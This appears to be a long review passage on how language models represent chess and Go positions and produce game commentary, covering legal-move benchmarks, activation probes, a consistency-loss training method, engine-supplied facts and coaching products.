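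*ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote about a leaderboard of the same name, reports that the list raised the share of legal moves by "Claude Opus" from 8% to 73%. The summary presents this as confirmation that language models don't maintain an adequate internal model of the board. The figures are hard to interpret because the summary doesn't identify the version of Opus or describe the prompt. The 8% is also far below what it reports for other recent models.

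The summary's explanation doesn't account for the 73% very well. The prompt listed the legal moves, so a program that picked from the list at random would play a legal move every time. A poor picture of the board therefore can't be the only reason Opus failed in the other 27% of cases. It may have ignored the list or written its move in a form the software rejected. Similar errors could also have lowered the 8%.

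Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, found many failures that have little to do with the board. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. On every turn, a model could request the current board, request the legal moves or make a move. It forfeited the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid command or did not move within ten exchanges. Models without reasoning lost 71.9% of their games this way, and reasoning models lost 24.4%.

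Every turn was a new conversation with no record of the game, so these models weren't losing track of earlier moves. Many of the forfeits may have been unrelated to chess. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, had no failures and won all its games. Because the models could choose whether to request the list, these results don't show how they would have done without it.

A model can also know which moves are legal without knowing what they do. GPT-4.1-mini could request the list of legal moves on every turn and still blundered on 31.3% of its moves, by the Lichess standard. In commentary, the list would rule out recommending an illegal move in the current position. But it wouldn't have stopped Gemini from calling the empty square h1 a vulnerable pawn and recommending Rd1 because of that pawn, since Rd1 was legal.

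For newer models, the summary reports "coherence", which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890 and Claude Fable 5 0.764. The low figures sound worse than they are, because one bad move spoils a whole game. If a model plays 40 moves per game and each is legal with probability p, independently of the others, its coherence is

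$$p \times p^{40} = p^{41}$$

A coherence of 0.915 then corresponds to about one illegal move in 460, and 0.764 to about one in 150. Competent human players almost never make illegal moves, but nearly all of the models' moves are still legal. Commentary offers more chances for error than a single move, since one paragraph can contain a dozen claims about different pieces and future positions.

### Rival explanations

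The experiments support the idea that an awkward encoding is one cause of errors in small models. Converting the position to a grid first helped Qwen3-8B, even though the question, the answer and the amount of writing hardly changed. But FEN differs from an ASCII board in several ways at once. It uses digits to represent runs of empty squares, puts all the ranks on one line and leaves no spaces between the pieces.

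Another possible explanation is tokenisation, the way text is cut into tokens before the model receives it. Without spaces, a chunk such as "rk" may arrive as one token, and the model must have learned in training which letters it contains before it can count squares. The spaces in an ASCII board probably give most pieces a token of their own, so comparing FEN with ASCII can't separate the effect of tokenisation from that of layout. Writing the troublesome rank as `r..q.rk.` would remove the digits but keep the characters together, while `r 2 q 1 r k 1` would keep the digits but separate the characters. Kim and colleagues tested neither version.

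Qwen3-32B's failed attempt offers a little evidence against tokenisation as the main cause. The model listed the r, 2, q, 1, r and k separately, so it could tell those characters apart. Its 5,090 characters of reasoning took about 2,048 tokens, or 2.5 characters per token, compared with roughly four in ordinary English, so the tokeniser evidently split chess notation mostly into short pieces. The model could still have missed the final 1 because it was part of a longer token, but it may equally have lost its place while counting.

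The Go experiment most directly supports weak tracking as the explanation, because the decline largely disappeared once LoGos no longer had to reconstruct the board. In chess, Hebbar and colleagues' audit found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly described the current position correctly but went wrong several moves into a variation. GPT-5's results on ChessQA suggest that this isn't a fixed limit for frontier models. A model that can write out the correct position after a dozen moves when asked may not do so while writing a paragraph of advice.

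A model might also rely on familiar patterns, describing what usually stands on a square instead of what stands there now. The Spectator's *LLM chess* noted that models' openings often make sense and that serious errors appear later, and suggested that the models were repeating openings from their training text. Weak tracking would also explain this decline, because later positions are both less familiar and more moves from the start. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving models unusual positions directly as FEN and asking about them before any moves are played. A model that relied on familiar patterns would do badly on these questions, while one that only lost track of moves would do well.

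A blog post on Lichess describes a similar study that rotated the board by 90 degrees, after which ChatGPT's evaluations had large errors. But rotation makes the position a different chess problem as well as a less familiar one, because pawns still move up and down the board and not sideways.

Qwen3-8B did better with ASCII boards than with FEN, and familiarity with the notation can't explain why. Wen and colleagues point out that FEN is common in chess databases, engines and forums, so models have almost certainly seen a great deal of it. But models may have seen many FEN lines without a board or any explanation of which piece stood where.

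The training experiments that isolate the effect of the encoding used Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear how well their results apply to the largest models. With reasoning on, GPT-5 scores 97% on ChessQA's structural questions, which leaves almost no room for a better format to help. The format could still matter when a frontier model answers without reasoning or has to follow a long variation while explaining it. A direct test would have current models comment on the same positions in both formats, with reasoning on and off, and would check every claim against the board.

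## Experiments on what a model encodes and what it writes

When a model's commentary puts a bishop on the wrong square, the model may never have worked out where the bishop is, or it may have computed the right square somewhere in its network and then written something else. The text looks the same in both cases. Hebbar and colleagues interpret misplaced pieces in commentary by open-weight models as a sign of "weak internal representations" of the board, but they examined only the text, so they could not rule out the second explanation.

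Researchers study a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They train a probe, usually a simple classifier, to predict a fact such as "a white knight stands on f3" from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the fact is decodable from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it when it writes.

### Reading off the next square

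An older method needs only the model's output probabilities. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) describes it for a model trained on games that record each move as a starting and ending square. After the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the researchers add "f1", where White has a bishop, and check which ending square the model predicts. A prediction of g1 suggests that the model has not encoded the piece as a bishop, because bishops don't move sideways, while g2 suggests that it has not encoded White's pawn on that square.

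Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, applied the idea to a small language model that they had trained on human chess comments. They gave it phrases such as "White's bishop on" and compared the probabilities of all 64 squares as the next word. They tested 500 positions with up to 12 phrases each, one for every type of piece on either side. Each row of the table is a separately trained model:

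| What the model received | Most probable square was right | Probability on right squares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the game | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| The moves so far | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| A list of pieces and their squares | 80.6% | 65.7% |
| Moves and list | 79.1% | 65.8% |
| Moves, list, attacks and descriptive tags | 72.6% | 58.9% |

Lee and colleagues give 1.6% as the score for random guessing, which is one square in 64. That is a little low, since a phrase about pawns can have up to eight right answers. The 15.4% is a better baseline because it shows how often a model can be right by relying only on typical piece placements, such as a castled king on g1.

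The model with the piece list could have copied every answer from its input, so missing information can't explain why its first choice was wrong about a fifth of the time. The model with the most information did even worse, although human judges preferred its comments to those of the simpler models. Lee and colleagues suspect that it misused some of the extra input.

They also found that the model's probability was concentrated on pieces that had just moved, occasionally even on an opponent's piece. Commentators usually write about the latest move, so the model may have been predicting what a commentator would mention next. The method can't distinguish this from an inaccurate representation of the board, but it can reveal a likely error whatever the cause, because it measures the probabilities from which the model would write its comment.

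### Boards inside models trained on games

Probes of activations became popular through Othello, a game in which players turn over each other's discs. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, researchers trained a model only on sequences of moves and recovered the full board from its activations. When they edited the activations to turn over a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Their probes were nonlinear, though, and a powerful enough probe might work out the board itself.

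Linear probes reduce that worry because they can only weight and add the numbers. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes recover the Othello board when each disc is labeled "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move. They had done poorly when the labels were black and white.

Karvonen found the same for chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained a 50-million-parameter model on 16 million Lichess games in plain text. Linear probes identified what stood on a square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the same network with random weights. The random network scores so well because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece. These easy squares don't explain the trained model's result, because leaving them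 out lowered the F1 score of a similar chess probe only from 0.99 to 0.98 in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024).

Karvonen also tested whether the model used the encoded board. He picked a piece that the model was about to move, say a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. He left the list of moves in the prompt unchanged.

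| Model | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The encoded board influenced which moves the model chose. At least 6.6% of the edited model's moves (92.0 − 85.4) were legal only if the piece was gone, such as a queen move onto its square, compared with at most 0.1% for the unedited model. Part of the rise from 40.5% to 92.0% could still be because the edit just discouraged the model from moving the piece.

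Balogh and Jelasity (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess models and tested them against an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke illegal replies. One model, trained on ten million random games, made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests, but the opponent forced it into an illegal move in 97.2% of games.

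In another set of games, the opponent tried to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. For the models with the most training data, only 2–19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, so the decoded board usually ruled out the move the model made. (One sentence in the paper describes these figures the other way round, but the table's caption and the paper's argument support this reading.) Training a probe together with the model hardly improved its resistance to these attacks either.

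The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where a model is about to output its move. In Karvonen's larger model, the board became clear at layer 12 of 16, so a model could use the board in its middle layers and still hold an unused copy in the last layer.

### A false piece list from Qwen2.5-32B

All of these models write moves rather than sentences. In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, Modenbach (2026) probed Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chatbot model with no added chess training. Modenbach gave it games as lists of moves and trained 737 linear probes for facts such as "my knight is on f3". On test data balanced between true and false cases, the median probe was right 96.6% of the time.

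The paper also prints an answer in which Qwen lists the pieces on the board after 18 moves by each side. Modenbach uses it to illustrate something else and doesn't comment on its accuracy. Replaying the game shows that nine of the 22 entries are false:

| Qwen's entry | What had happened | Entry true until |
|---|---|---|
| White king on d1 | The king never left e1 | Never true |
| White knight on d6 | Moved to b7 | Move 17 |
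| White bishop on b2 | Moved to e5 | Move 18 |
| White pawn on a2 | Captured | Move 3 |
| Black bishop on e4 | Moved to f5 | Move 14 |
| Black bishop on f5 | Moved to g6 | Move 17 |
| Black pawn on a5 | Moved to a4 | Move 18 |
| Black pawn on b5 | Captured | Move 14 |
| Black pawn on d6 | Captured | Move 6 |

Eight of the nine entries had been true earlier in the game. Qwen listed White's knight and White's bishop on both their old and new squares. It listed one black bishop on two former squares but not on its current one. It also omitted 14 of the 27 pieces on the board, including White's queen. The outdated entries look as if Qwen had copied squares from the move list without removing the ones that later moves had emptied.

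The probes don't show that Qwen encoded the right board and wrote the wrong one. Modenbach doesn't report what they returned for this position. And if each of the 737 probes is wrong 3.4% of the time, together they make about 25 errors per position, so a board assembled from them could be less accurate than Qwen's list.

Outside chess, researchers have probed models at the moment of an error. In one task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to return one of about 50 values. When it returned the wrong one, a probe of the last layer still found the right value 73.9% of the time.

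Comparing a probe only with a model's written answers can make information seem better hidden than it is. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" separated them almost as well, with a score of 0.89. The "yes" score was always higher, so the written answer never changed, but requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

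Villuri and colleagues also tested whether models could follow an ant's moves on a grid, which resembles following a chess piece. On long paths, there was almost nothing to recover. The probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the model's own scores. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59. Models can thus fail to encode the information or fail to use what they encode, even on the same kind of task.

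Researchers studying commentary should compare the probe's answer, the probabilities of the possible next words, and the word the model writes, all at the point where a false statement begins. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Modenbach did this, since one study had only the probabilities and the other didn't probe the false list. Researchers would also need to rule out clues in the prose. Villuri and colleagues found that, when models wrote freely, ten simple features of the visible answer predicted its correctness at least as well as probes did.

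A model's explanation can also reflect the move it chose better than it reflects the correct move. In one round of Parfenova's guessing test, GPT-4.1-mini was given its own explanations with the moves deleted and had to recover them. It named the move it had chosen 38–40% of the time and the correct move only 6–9% of the time. Some of the matches with its earlier choice probably came from GPT-4.1-mini choosing the same move again, because two other models recovered that choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

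### Training a classifier on the commentary

Ananthula and Kumarappan tried to link facts and prose during training, with a method they call verifier-coupled reasoning. Each training example is a sequence of three parts separated by markers: the context (such as a Go position), a rationale in ordinary language, and a short claim that a verifier can check. In the Go experiment, the claim is a label for Black's chance of winning, and KataGo supplies the correct label.

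They add a small classifier, the consistency head, to the model. It averages the activations $h_i$ over the $n$ tokens of the rationale and predicts the verifier's label from the average:

$$\hat{y} = g\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{rationale}} h_i\right)$$

Here $g$ is a single linear layer. Training then minimizes a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}}L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}}L_{\text{cons}}$$

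$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual language-model loss, which rewards the model for predicting each next token of the training text. $L_{\text{claim}}$ penalizes wrong claims, and $L_{\text{cons}}$ penalizes wrong predictions by the consistency head. The two λs set how much these extra losses count. Since $L_{\text{cons}}$ also changes the model's own weights, it pushes the model to store the verifier's answer in its activations at the rationale's tokens.

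For Go, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained a four-layer model from scratch on 3,373 positions and tested it on 375. They grouped KataGo's win rates into ten bins, each ten percentage points wide.

| Training | Consistency head picks the right bin |
|---|---|
| Language-model loss only | 1.6% |
| Plus a numerical win-rate estimate | 25.1% |
| Language-model loss and consistency loss | 78.7% |
| All three | 81.1% |
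| All three, with shuffled labels for the head | 16.0% |

The reported comparison between 81.1% and 25.1% is unfair because nothing trains the consistency head without the consistency loss, so the 25.1% comes from a classifier with random weights. It is also lower than a constant guess would score. The lowest and highest bins together hold about 56% of the positions, so always naming the more common of the two would be right at least 28% of the time. A fair control would be to freeze the model trained without the consistency loss and then train the same classifier on its activations.

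### Did the Go comments contain the answer?

The 81.1% is also less impressive if the commentary reveals the win rate. According to one passage in the appendix, templates generated the commentary for this small model from the balance of stones, control of the centre and KataGo's win probability, while the experiments with larger models used human reviews. In another, less specific passage, the dataset's commentary is described as authentic expert analysis and not synthetic templates, and the paper's printed example reads like a human review.

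Other results in the paper fit the template explanation better. When Ananthula and Kumarappan swapped in commentary from another position, the head gave the other position's label 55% of the time and the original position's label 14% of the time, so it was relying mostly on the comment rather than the stones. GPT-OSS 20B, a far larger model trained with human reviews, chose the right win-rate bin in only 31.5% of 200 test positions. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-OSS 20B had only 1,000 training positions and eight other labels to learn. Still, it would be strange for a four-layer network with no prior training to judge Go positions so much better than GPT-OSS 20B.

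The small model's numerical estimate of the win rate has an average error of only 2.8 percentage points, but it is based on the activations at the claim token, which already names a ten-point bin. Guessing the middle of that bin would give an average error of 2.5 points if the win rates were spread evenly within it.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to sort Go comments by their associated win rates. Even with authentic comments, it wouldn't show that the model can write accurate ones, because the comments were part of the input.

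A simpler experiment with artificial data gives better evidence that activations over a rationale can affect a claim. The researchers copied those activations from one example into another and checked which claim the model then produced. After consistency training, the claim followed the copied activations in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% without it. This test doesn't use the consistency head, so the untrained classifier doesn't affect the result. But it used only 64 pairs of examples for each version, and each claim was a single token standing for one of eight possible states.

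### Correct labels, wrong algorithm

In the experiment on computer code, the model did generate prose. It received a short program and wrote an explanation, along with labels for properties such as the running time. In the version with 12 properties, the consistency head recovered the labels from the explanation's activations 98.6% of the time, a rate Ananthula and Kumarappan call coupling. Without the consistency loss, the rate was 28.6%, not far above the 22% expected from random guessing.

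Yet the model's explanations described other programs. Given selection sort, which puts a list in order, the model correctly labelled the running time as proportional to the square of the list's length, but explained that the program adds up a list in a single pass. Given a test for prime numbers, it described binary search. In a version with three possible running times, the explanations gave the right one in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

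A transformer can produce this combination because its activations at each word of the explanation also depend on the preceding program. They can encode the program's running time even when the word is part of a sentence about something else.

Ananthula and Kumarappan then raised $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ in steps from 1 to 10,000. Coupling stayed at 100%, and the accuracy of the prose stayed between 20% and 30%, with no upward trend. The consistency head had learned its task within the first epoch (one pass through the training data). $L_{\text{cons}}$ was close to zero from then on, so increasing its weight had little effect.

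A more basic reason is that $L_{\text{cons}}$ depends on whether the classifier can find the label in the activations. If it can, a false sentence does not increase the loss. The paper slightly overstates this by saying that only $L_{\text{LM}}$ has a gradient path to the emitted tokens. Both losses change the same network, so $L_{\text{cons}}$ can alter the wording indirectly, but it never rewards a true sentence over a false one.

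Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge that they trained the model on programs paired with mismatched explanations, so $L_{\text{LM}}$ rewarded it for describing a different algorithm from the one it was given. The mismatch may also explain why the running times were right less often than chance. A model that already had general language training did no better than one trained from scratch, which rules out poor fluency as the cause but not the mismatched data.

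The experiment therefore can't show how often a model trained on accurate explanations would encode a fact and then write something false. It does show that near-perfect coupling doesn't guarantee accurate prose, because one counterexample is enough, even an artificial one. The argument about $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ still holds, because it follows from what the loss measures. A Go or chess model trained this way could encode KataGo's or Stockfish's evaluation in its activations and still write about a stone or a bishop that isn't there.

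## Supplying facts from an engine while the model writes

A language model doesn't have to work out the board alone. A rules library or an engine can supply facts, and the model can turn them into prose. Developers have tried four main designs, which differ in what the program passes to the model:

| Design | What the model receives | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Control codes | A few labels, such as "blunder" | Every other fact in the comment |
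| Concepts | The names of themes that a move affects | Which pieces and squares are involved |
| Tools | Answers to questions it asks | What to ask and what the answers mean |
| Rejection loop | A verdict on its last attempt | A better attempt |

### Labels from Leela

Control codes, which are labels used to steer what a model writes, are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, Lee and colleagues trained BART, a small language model, on about 374,000 amateur comments from GameKnot. They wanted it to follow an engine's judgement rather than the amateurs', so they first used other models to label each comment with what it said, such as how good the move was or which alternative it recommended. If an amateur called a strong move a mistake, the label was "mistake". BART learned to match its wording to the label, whether or not the label was right.

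When BART wrote new comments, the labels came from Leela, a strong neural-network chess engine. The quality label depended on the difference between Leela's estimated chance of winning after the move played and its estimate after the best move.

Crowdworkers who had solved simple checkmate puzzles then chose between these comments and those of other models. The table shows how often a majority preferred the version with Leela's labels:

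| Kind of comment | Against a model with no information about the game | Against a model with the board but no labels | Against GAC, the 2018 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the move | 55% | 59% | 72% |
| Judging the move | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Comparing moves | 67% | 54% | 72% |

The comparison with the model that had the board but no labels best isolates Leela's contribution. Each percentage comes from 100 comparisons, so results between about 40% and 60% could be due to chance. Over all three kinds of comment, the model with labels won 168 of 300 comparisons, a slight lead. The judges' preferences were a poor measure of accuracy, because a model given no information about the game won 45 of 100 comparisons of comments that described moves.

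The labels covered only a small part of each comment. In one example, Leela rated a move as good, and BART began its comment with an exclamation mark, the usual symbol for a good move, but then misstated which of White's rooks could move. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning errors often concerned facts missing from the input, and suggested richer labels as one remedy.

### Naming the themes of a move

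Kim, Goh and colleagues tried to give GPT-4o some of the reasons behind an engine's score as well as the score itself. They first used Stockfish 8, an old version that can rate a position on named concepts such as king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop from promoting), to rate 200,000 positions. For each concept, they took the highest-rated and lowest-rated 5% of positions and trained a linear classifier on Leela's activations to distinguish the two groups.

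The classifier gives a direction $v_c$ for each concept $c$. If $h$ stands for Leela's activations, the effect of a move on the concept is

$$\Delta_c = v_c \cdot h_{\text{after}} - v_c \cdot h_{\text{before}}$$

GPT-4o receives the names of the concepts that changed most. For a black queen move to d3, these were pawns, Black's passed pawns and White's king safety. On its own, GPT-4o had wrongly written that the move avoided exchanges. Given the engine's evaluation, it wrongly claimed that the move threatened a capture on f1. Given the concepts, it wrote that the queen supported Black's passed pawn on c3.

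The percentages show how often the study's five players found each type of error in comments on 50 moves:

| | GPT-4o alone | With engine evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Illegal move or nonexistent piece | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Wrong about tactics | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Wrong about long-term advantages | 28% | 26% | 28% |
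| Wrong verdict on the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

When its prompt included concepts, GPT-4o scored close to the 0.62 that the players gave human comments for correctness. The same prompt also listed every attack on an enemy piece, to prevent invented pieces and illegal moves. The comparison has no version with the attack list but without the concepts, so a simple list from a rules library might have produced much of the improvement.

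A concept name such as "White king safety" also leaves out details like which piece threatens the king, and a writer can discuss it without naming a move. The comment on the queen move ended with the claim that the move kept up the pressure and maintained the initiative, which would suit many positions. Vagueness can't explain the whole gain, though, because the players also rated the comments with concepts as more complete (0.59, compared with 0.49 for the engine evaluation alone).

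Wrong verdicts didn't become less common when GPT-4o had the engine's evaluation. The players may sometimes have disagreed with the engine, or GPT-4o may have misread the numbers. Models can fail to use the information they receive. In a separate test on mate-in-one puzzles, adding the engine's answer to the prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate from 56.4% to 98.2%, but ChessGPT, a smaller model trained on chess text, still failed on 43.7% of the puzzles.

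### Letting the model look things up

With tools, the model decides which facts it needs. Hebbar and colleagues let four models use the chess tools of ACT-Eval's judge, including Stockfish, before writing. The table compares their commentary without and with tools:

| Model | Sub-claim error rate | Factual precision | Atomic recall | F1 for bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 53.9% → 59.4% | 44.6% → 44.0% | 12.5 → 97.6 |
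| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 55.3% → 56.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% | 22.2 → 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% → 7.5% | 74.3% → 74.1% | 58.2% → 60.9% | 22.2 → 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 57.1% | 30.1% → 57.2% | 23.3 → 64.3 |

GPT-5.4's error rate fell by more than half and DeepSeek's by even more. A model that can look up which squares a queen attacks no longer has to work this out from FEN.

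The jump in GPT-5.4's F1 score has a simpler explanation. Stockfish determines which moves count as bad, and one of the tools can return Stockfish's verdict on a move. GPT-5.4 could therefore request the number that determined the right answer and put it into words, which doesn't require knowing the rules of chess. It had done no better than chance without tools, but with them it criticized 43 of the 265 moves, including all 41 bad ones.

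Hebbar and colleagues likewise conclude that the gain comes mainly from using the engine's evidence, not from better chess judgement. They could have tested judgement by giving the models the rules tools without the engine, which would have shown whether an accurate picture of the board helps a model recognize a bad move.

Gemini had the same tools but reached an F1 of only 50.0. Its published percentages are consistent with it catching nine of 20 bad moves. ACT-Eval counts a bad move as missed if the commentary doesn't mention it, so Gemini may have received Stockfish's evaluation and left it out. Or it may have rarely called Stockfish, which would fit the small changes in its other scores.

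On the same positions, GPT-5.4's tool-assisted commentary scored 52.2% for factual precision with Gemini as the judge and 57.3% with GPT-5.4 itself. Gemini didn't judge the versions without tools, so its scores can't be used to measure how much the tools improved precision.

### Fewer errors, but nearly as many false claims

GPT-5.4's precision rose by only 5.5 percentage points, even though its sub-claim error rate fell by more than half. Claude's precision barely changed, and Gemini's stayed the same. An atomic claim fails if any of its sub-claims fails, so a claim with more sub-claims has more ways to fail.

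If errors are independent, each sub-claim is false with probability $e$, and every atomic claim has $k$ sub-claims, then precision is $(1-e)^k$. GPT-5.4's figures without tools imply about 2.5 sub-claims per atomic claim, since $0.78^{2.5} \approx 0.54$. If $k$ had stayed at 2.5, precision with tools would have been $0.908^{2.5}$, or about 79%. The reported 59.4% requires $k$ to rise to about 5.4.

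Errors probably aren't independent, but a weaker argument doesn't need them to be. If every false atomic claim contains at least one false sub-claim, there can't be more false atomic claims than false sub-claims. With $A$ atomic claims and $S$ sub-claims in total,

$$(1-\text{precision})\,A \le e\,S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{S}{A} \ge \frac{1-\text{precision}}{e}.$$

For GPT-5.4 with tools, this gives 0.406 / 0.092, or at least 4.4 sub-claims per atomic claim. The minimum rises for the other models too:

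| Model | Fewest sub-claims per atomic claim, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The models may have put more facts into each claim when they had tools. A model that can request an engine line might copy five moves from it instead of mentioning one threat, and each extra move could be wrong.

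But these are minimums, so the actual numbers may not have changed. If GPT-5.4's atomic claims had 4.4 sub-claims in both conditions, each false claim would contain about two false sub-claims on average without tools, and only one with tools. This is plausible, since one misplaced bishop can make several statements false at once. Tools would prevent many such clusters of errors but leave isolated mistakes, each of which still makes a whole claim false.

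The scoring may also contribute. The judge can reject an atomic claim for a false causal link even if every fact in it is true. In that case, the minimums in the table would be too high. Hebbar and colleagues don't give the number of sub-claims per atomic claim or explain the small gain in precision. They have released their framework and benchmark, so another team could repeat the experiment and count the sub-claims.

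The 9.2% error rate makes GPT-5.4's commentary sound more reliable than it was. By its own verdicts, about four in ten of its atomic claims still contained something false.

### Knowing what to ask

Tools helped only some models find the ideas that experts considered important. DeepSeek's recall rose by 27 percentage points and Claude's by 13, while GPT-5.4's and Gemini's hardly changed. Even Gemini, which had the highest recall at 60.9%, missed about four in ten of the experts' ideas.

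Some of the improvement may come from the way ACT-Eval measures recall. As Hebbar and colleagues describe it, the judge compares only verified claims with the gold atoms. If DeepSeek's commentary without tools contained the right idea but put a piece on the wrong square, it might get no credit. If tools corrected the square, the same idea might get full credit, and recall would rise even though the commentary contained no new ideas.

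Legality checks and board lookups removed most of the simple errors, and wrong verdicts on moves became rare. The remaining errors were mostly tactical. Models overlooked defences, misjudged whether an idea worked, or called a continuation forced when it wasn't. A board lookup can't prevent these errors, so the model has to query the engine at the right time and about the right position.

### Rejecting a move and asking again

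A program can also wait for the model's answer and send it back if it is wrong. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested one such method, LLM-Modulo, on 300 puzzles (600 positions in all) with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves. One checker, or critic, tests whether the move is legal, and the other uses Stockfish to test whether it brings checkmate closer. If either rejects the move, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to ten tries in total.

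RedPajama 3B, a small general-purpose model, improved a great deal:

| Method | Positions with a valid move | Positions with a best move |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 19.3% | 1.2% |
| Up to ten tries without feedback | 50.8% | 2.0% |
| Up to ten tries with feedback | 95.3% | 21.2% |

The paper's summary compares the results with feedback to those from a single try. Ten tries without feedback are a fairer baseline, because extra attempts alone raised the share of positions with a valid move to 50.8%. The feedback also listed the legal moves after an illegal one, so RedPajama only had to copy a move from the list.

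The rise in best moves is less impressive than it looks for a similar reason. In one of Tang's examples, Black has a mate in one:

```
3r4/6Rp/pk6/1p3B2/5N2/P3pbP1/1P5P/4K3 b - - 3 36
```

The model first suggested moving the bishop to e2. The critic replied that this lost the forced mate and listed the 32 other legal moves, and the model then chose the right one, Rd1. A program that tried ten different legal moves at random would find this mate 30% of the time (10/33). With 50 legal moves, as in Tang's other example, and a single solution, it would succeed 20% of the time. RedPajama's 21.2% is therefore about what random guessing without repeats might achieve, although RedPajama sometimes repeated moves and some positions may have had several solutions.

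Feedback didn't help every model. The base version of ChessGPT found a best move in 58.7% of positions with ten tries and no feedback, but in only 33.8% with feedback. Tang suggests the method is less useful for models that have already learned some of the knowledge the critics supply.

An answer can pass both critics with a false explanation, because they check only the move. In the position above, Rd1 is mate because the bishop on f3 protects the rook and guards e2, while the pawn on e3 guards d2 and f2. If a model played Rd1 and explained that a black knight protected the rook, both critics would accept the answer, although Black has no knight. A model can also find the right move without being able to explain it. Tang's KinGPT, trained only on positions paired with their best moves, solved 84.6% of the positions but can't write commentary.

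To use such a loop for commentary, developers would need a critic that can evaluate sentences. Tang proposes critics for a model's written reasoning but didn't test any. ACT-Eval's judge could catch some errors, but a loop that requested new commentary until the judge accepted it would let through the errors the judge misses.

### Coaches already in use

Developers of chess-coaching products face the same problem, with users who are paying or impatient. In their own accounts, the developers give few measurements but explain where the facts come from and what still goes wrong.

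*Building a Chess Coach* (Dole and Steinskog, 2026) describes the game review in a chess app from the company Take Take Take. Stockfish analyses the game, and separate programs look for patterns such as forks, pins and doubled pawns. The human-move predictor Maia estimates how hard a move would be to find at the player's level. The language model is only supposed to put these findings into English, not calculate anything itself.

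In one of Steinskog's own games, his opponent pushed a pawn to f5, which Stockfish rated as a bad move. The pattern detectors found that the push threatened to trap the queen with a bishop move to g5, and that capturing a central pawn would secure an escape square. With these facts, the model can explain the threat and the answer to it. If a detector made a mistake, however, the model could repeat the error in good English.

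Dole and Steinskog test the system on 16 scenarios from real games and use an LLM judge to help grade the answers. Gemini Flash passed about 75% and Claude, with more thinking, just under 60%, a difference of about three scenarios. They don't describe checking each comment before a player sees it, and their target of under three seconds per response leaves little time to do so. They acknowledge that hallucinations still occur.

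Players can mark a comment as bad, which sends it to a coding agent. The agent investigates and may propose a change to the prompt or the detectors, and a person reviews any change it proposes. During the talk, a presenter reported a comment without checking whether it was wrong. The agent asked what was wrong with it, and the presenter admitted that nothing was. This process can correct false alarms, but it relies on players to notice the real errors, which are often hard to see.

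*Running a Chess YouTube Channel Entirely by AI* (Steinfurt, 2026) describes a system from the company TNG that makes narrated videos about Lichess games. In an early version, scripts chose the facts and a model described them. Now an agent decides which positions to investigate, using tools for legal moves, engine evaluations, checks, captures and threats. The tools also identify tempting bad moves, because a learner may need to know why they fail.

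Steinfurt informally estimates that about one video in twenty has a very strange description, such as one that misses a checkmate. This probably covers only glaring errors. He used to want to watch the videos before publication, but is now more willing to let the system publish them and remove bad ones later. In ACT-Eval, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Steinfurt considers the best model for chess, got 74.1% of its atomic claims right when it had tools. At that rate, if each video made ten such claims and the errors were independent, only about 5% of videos would be free of false claims ($0.741^{10} \approx 0.05$). Steinfurt's agent may do better, because it can investigate a game at length and ACT-Eval includes many difficult positions.

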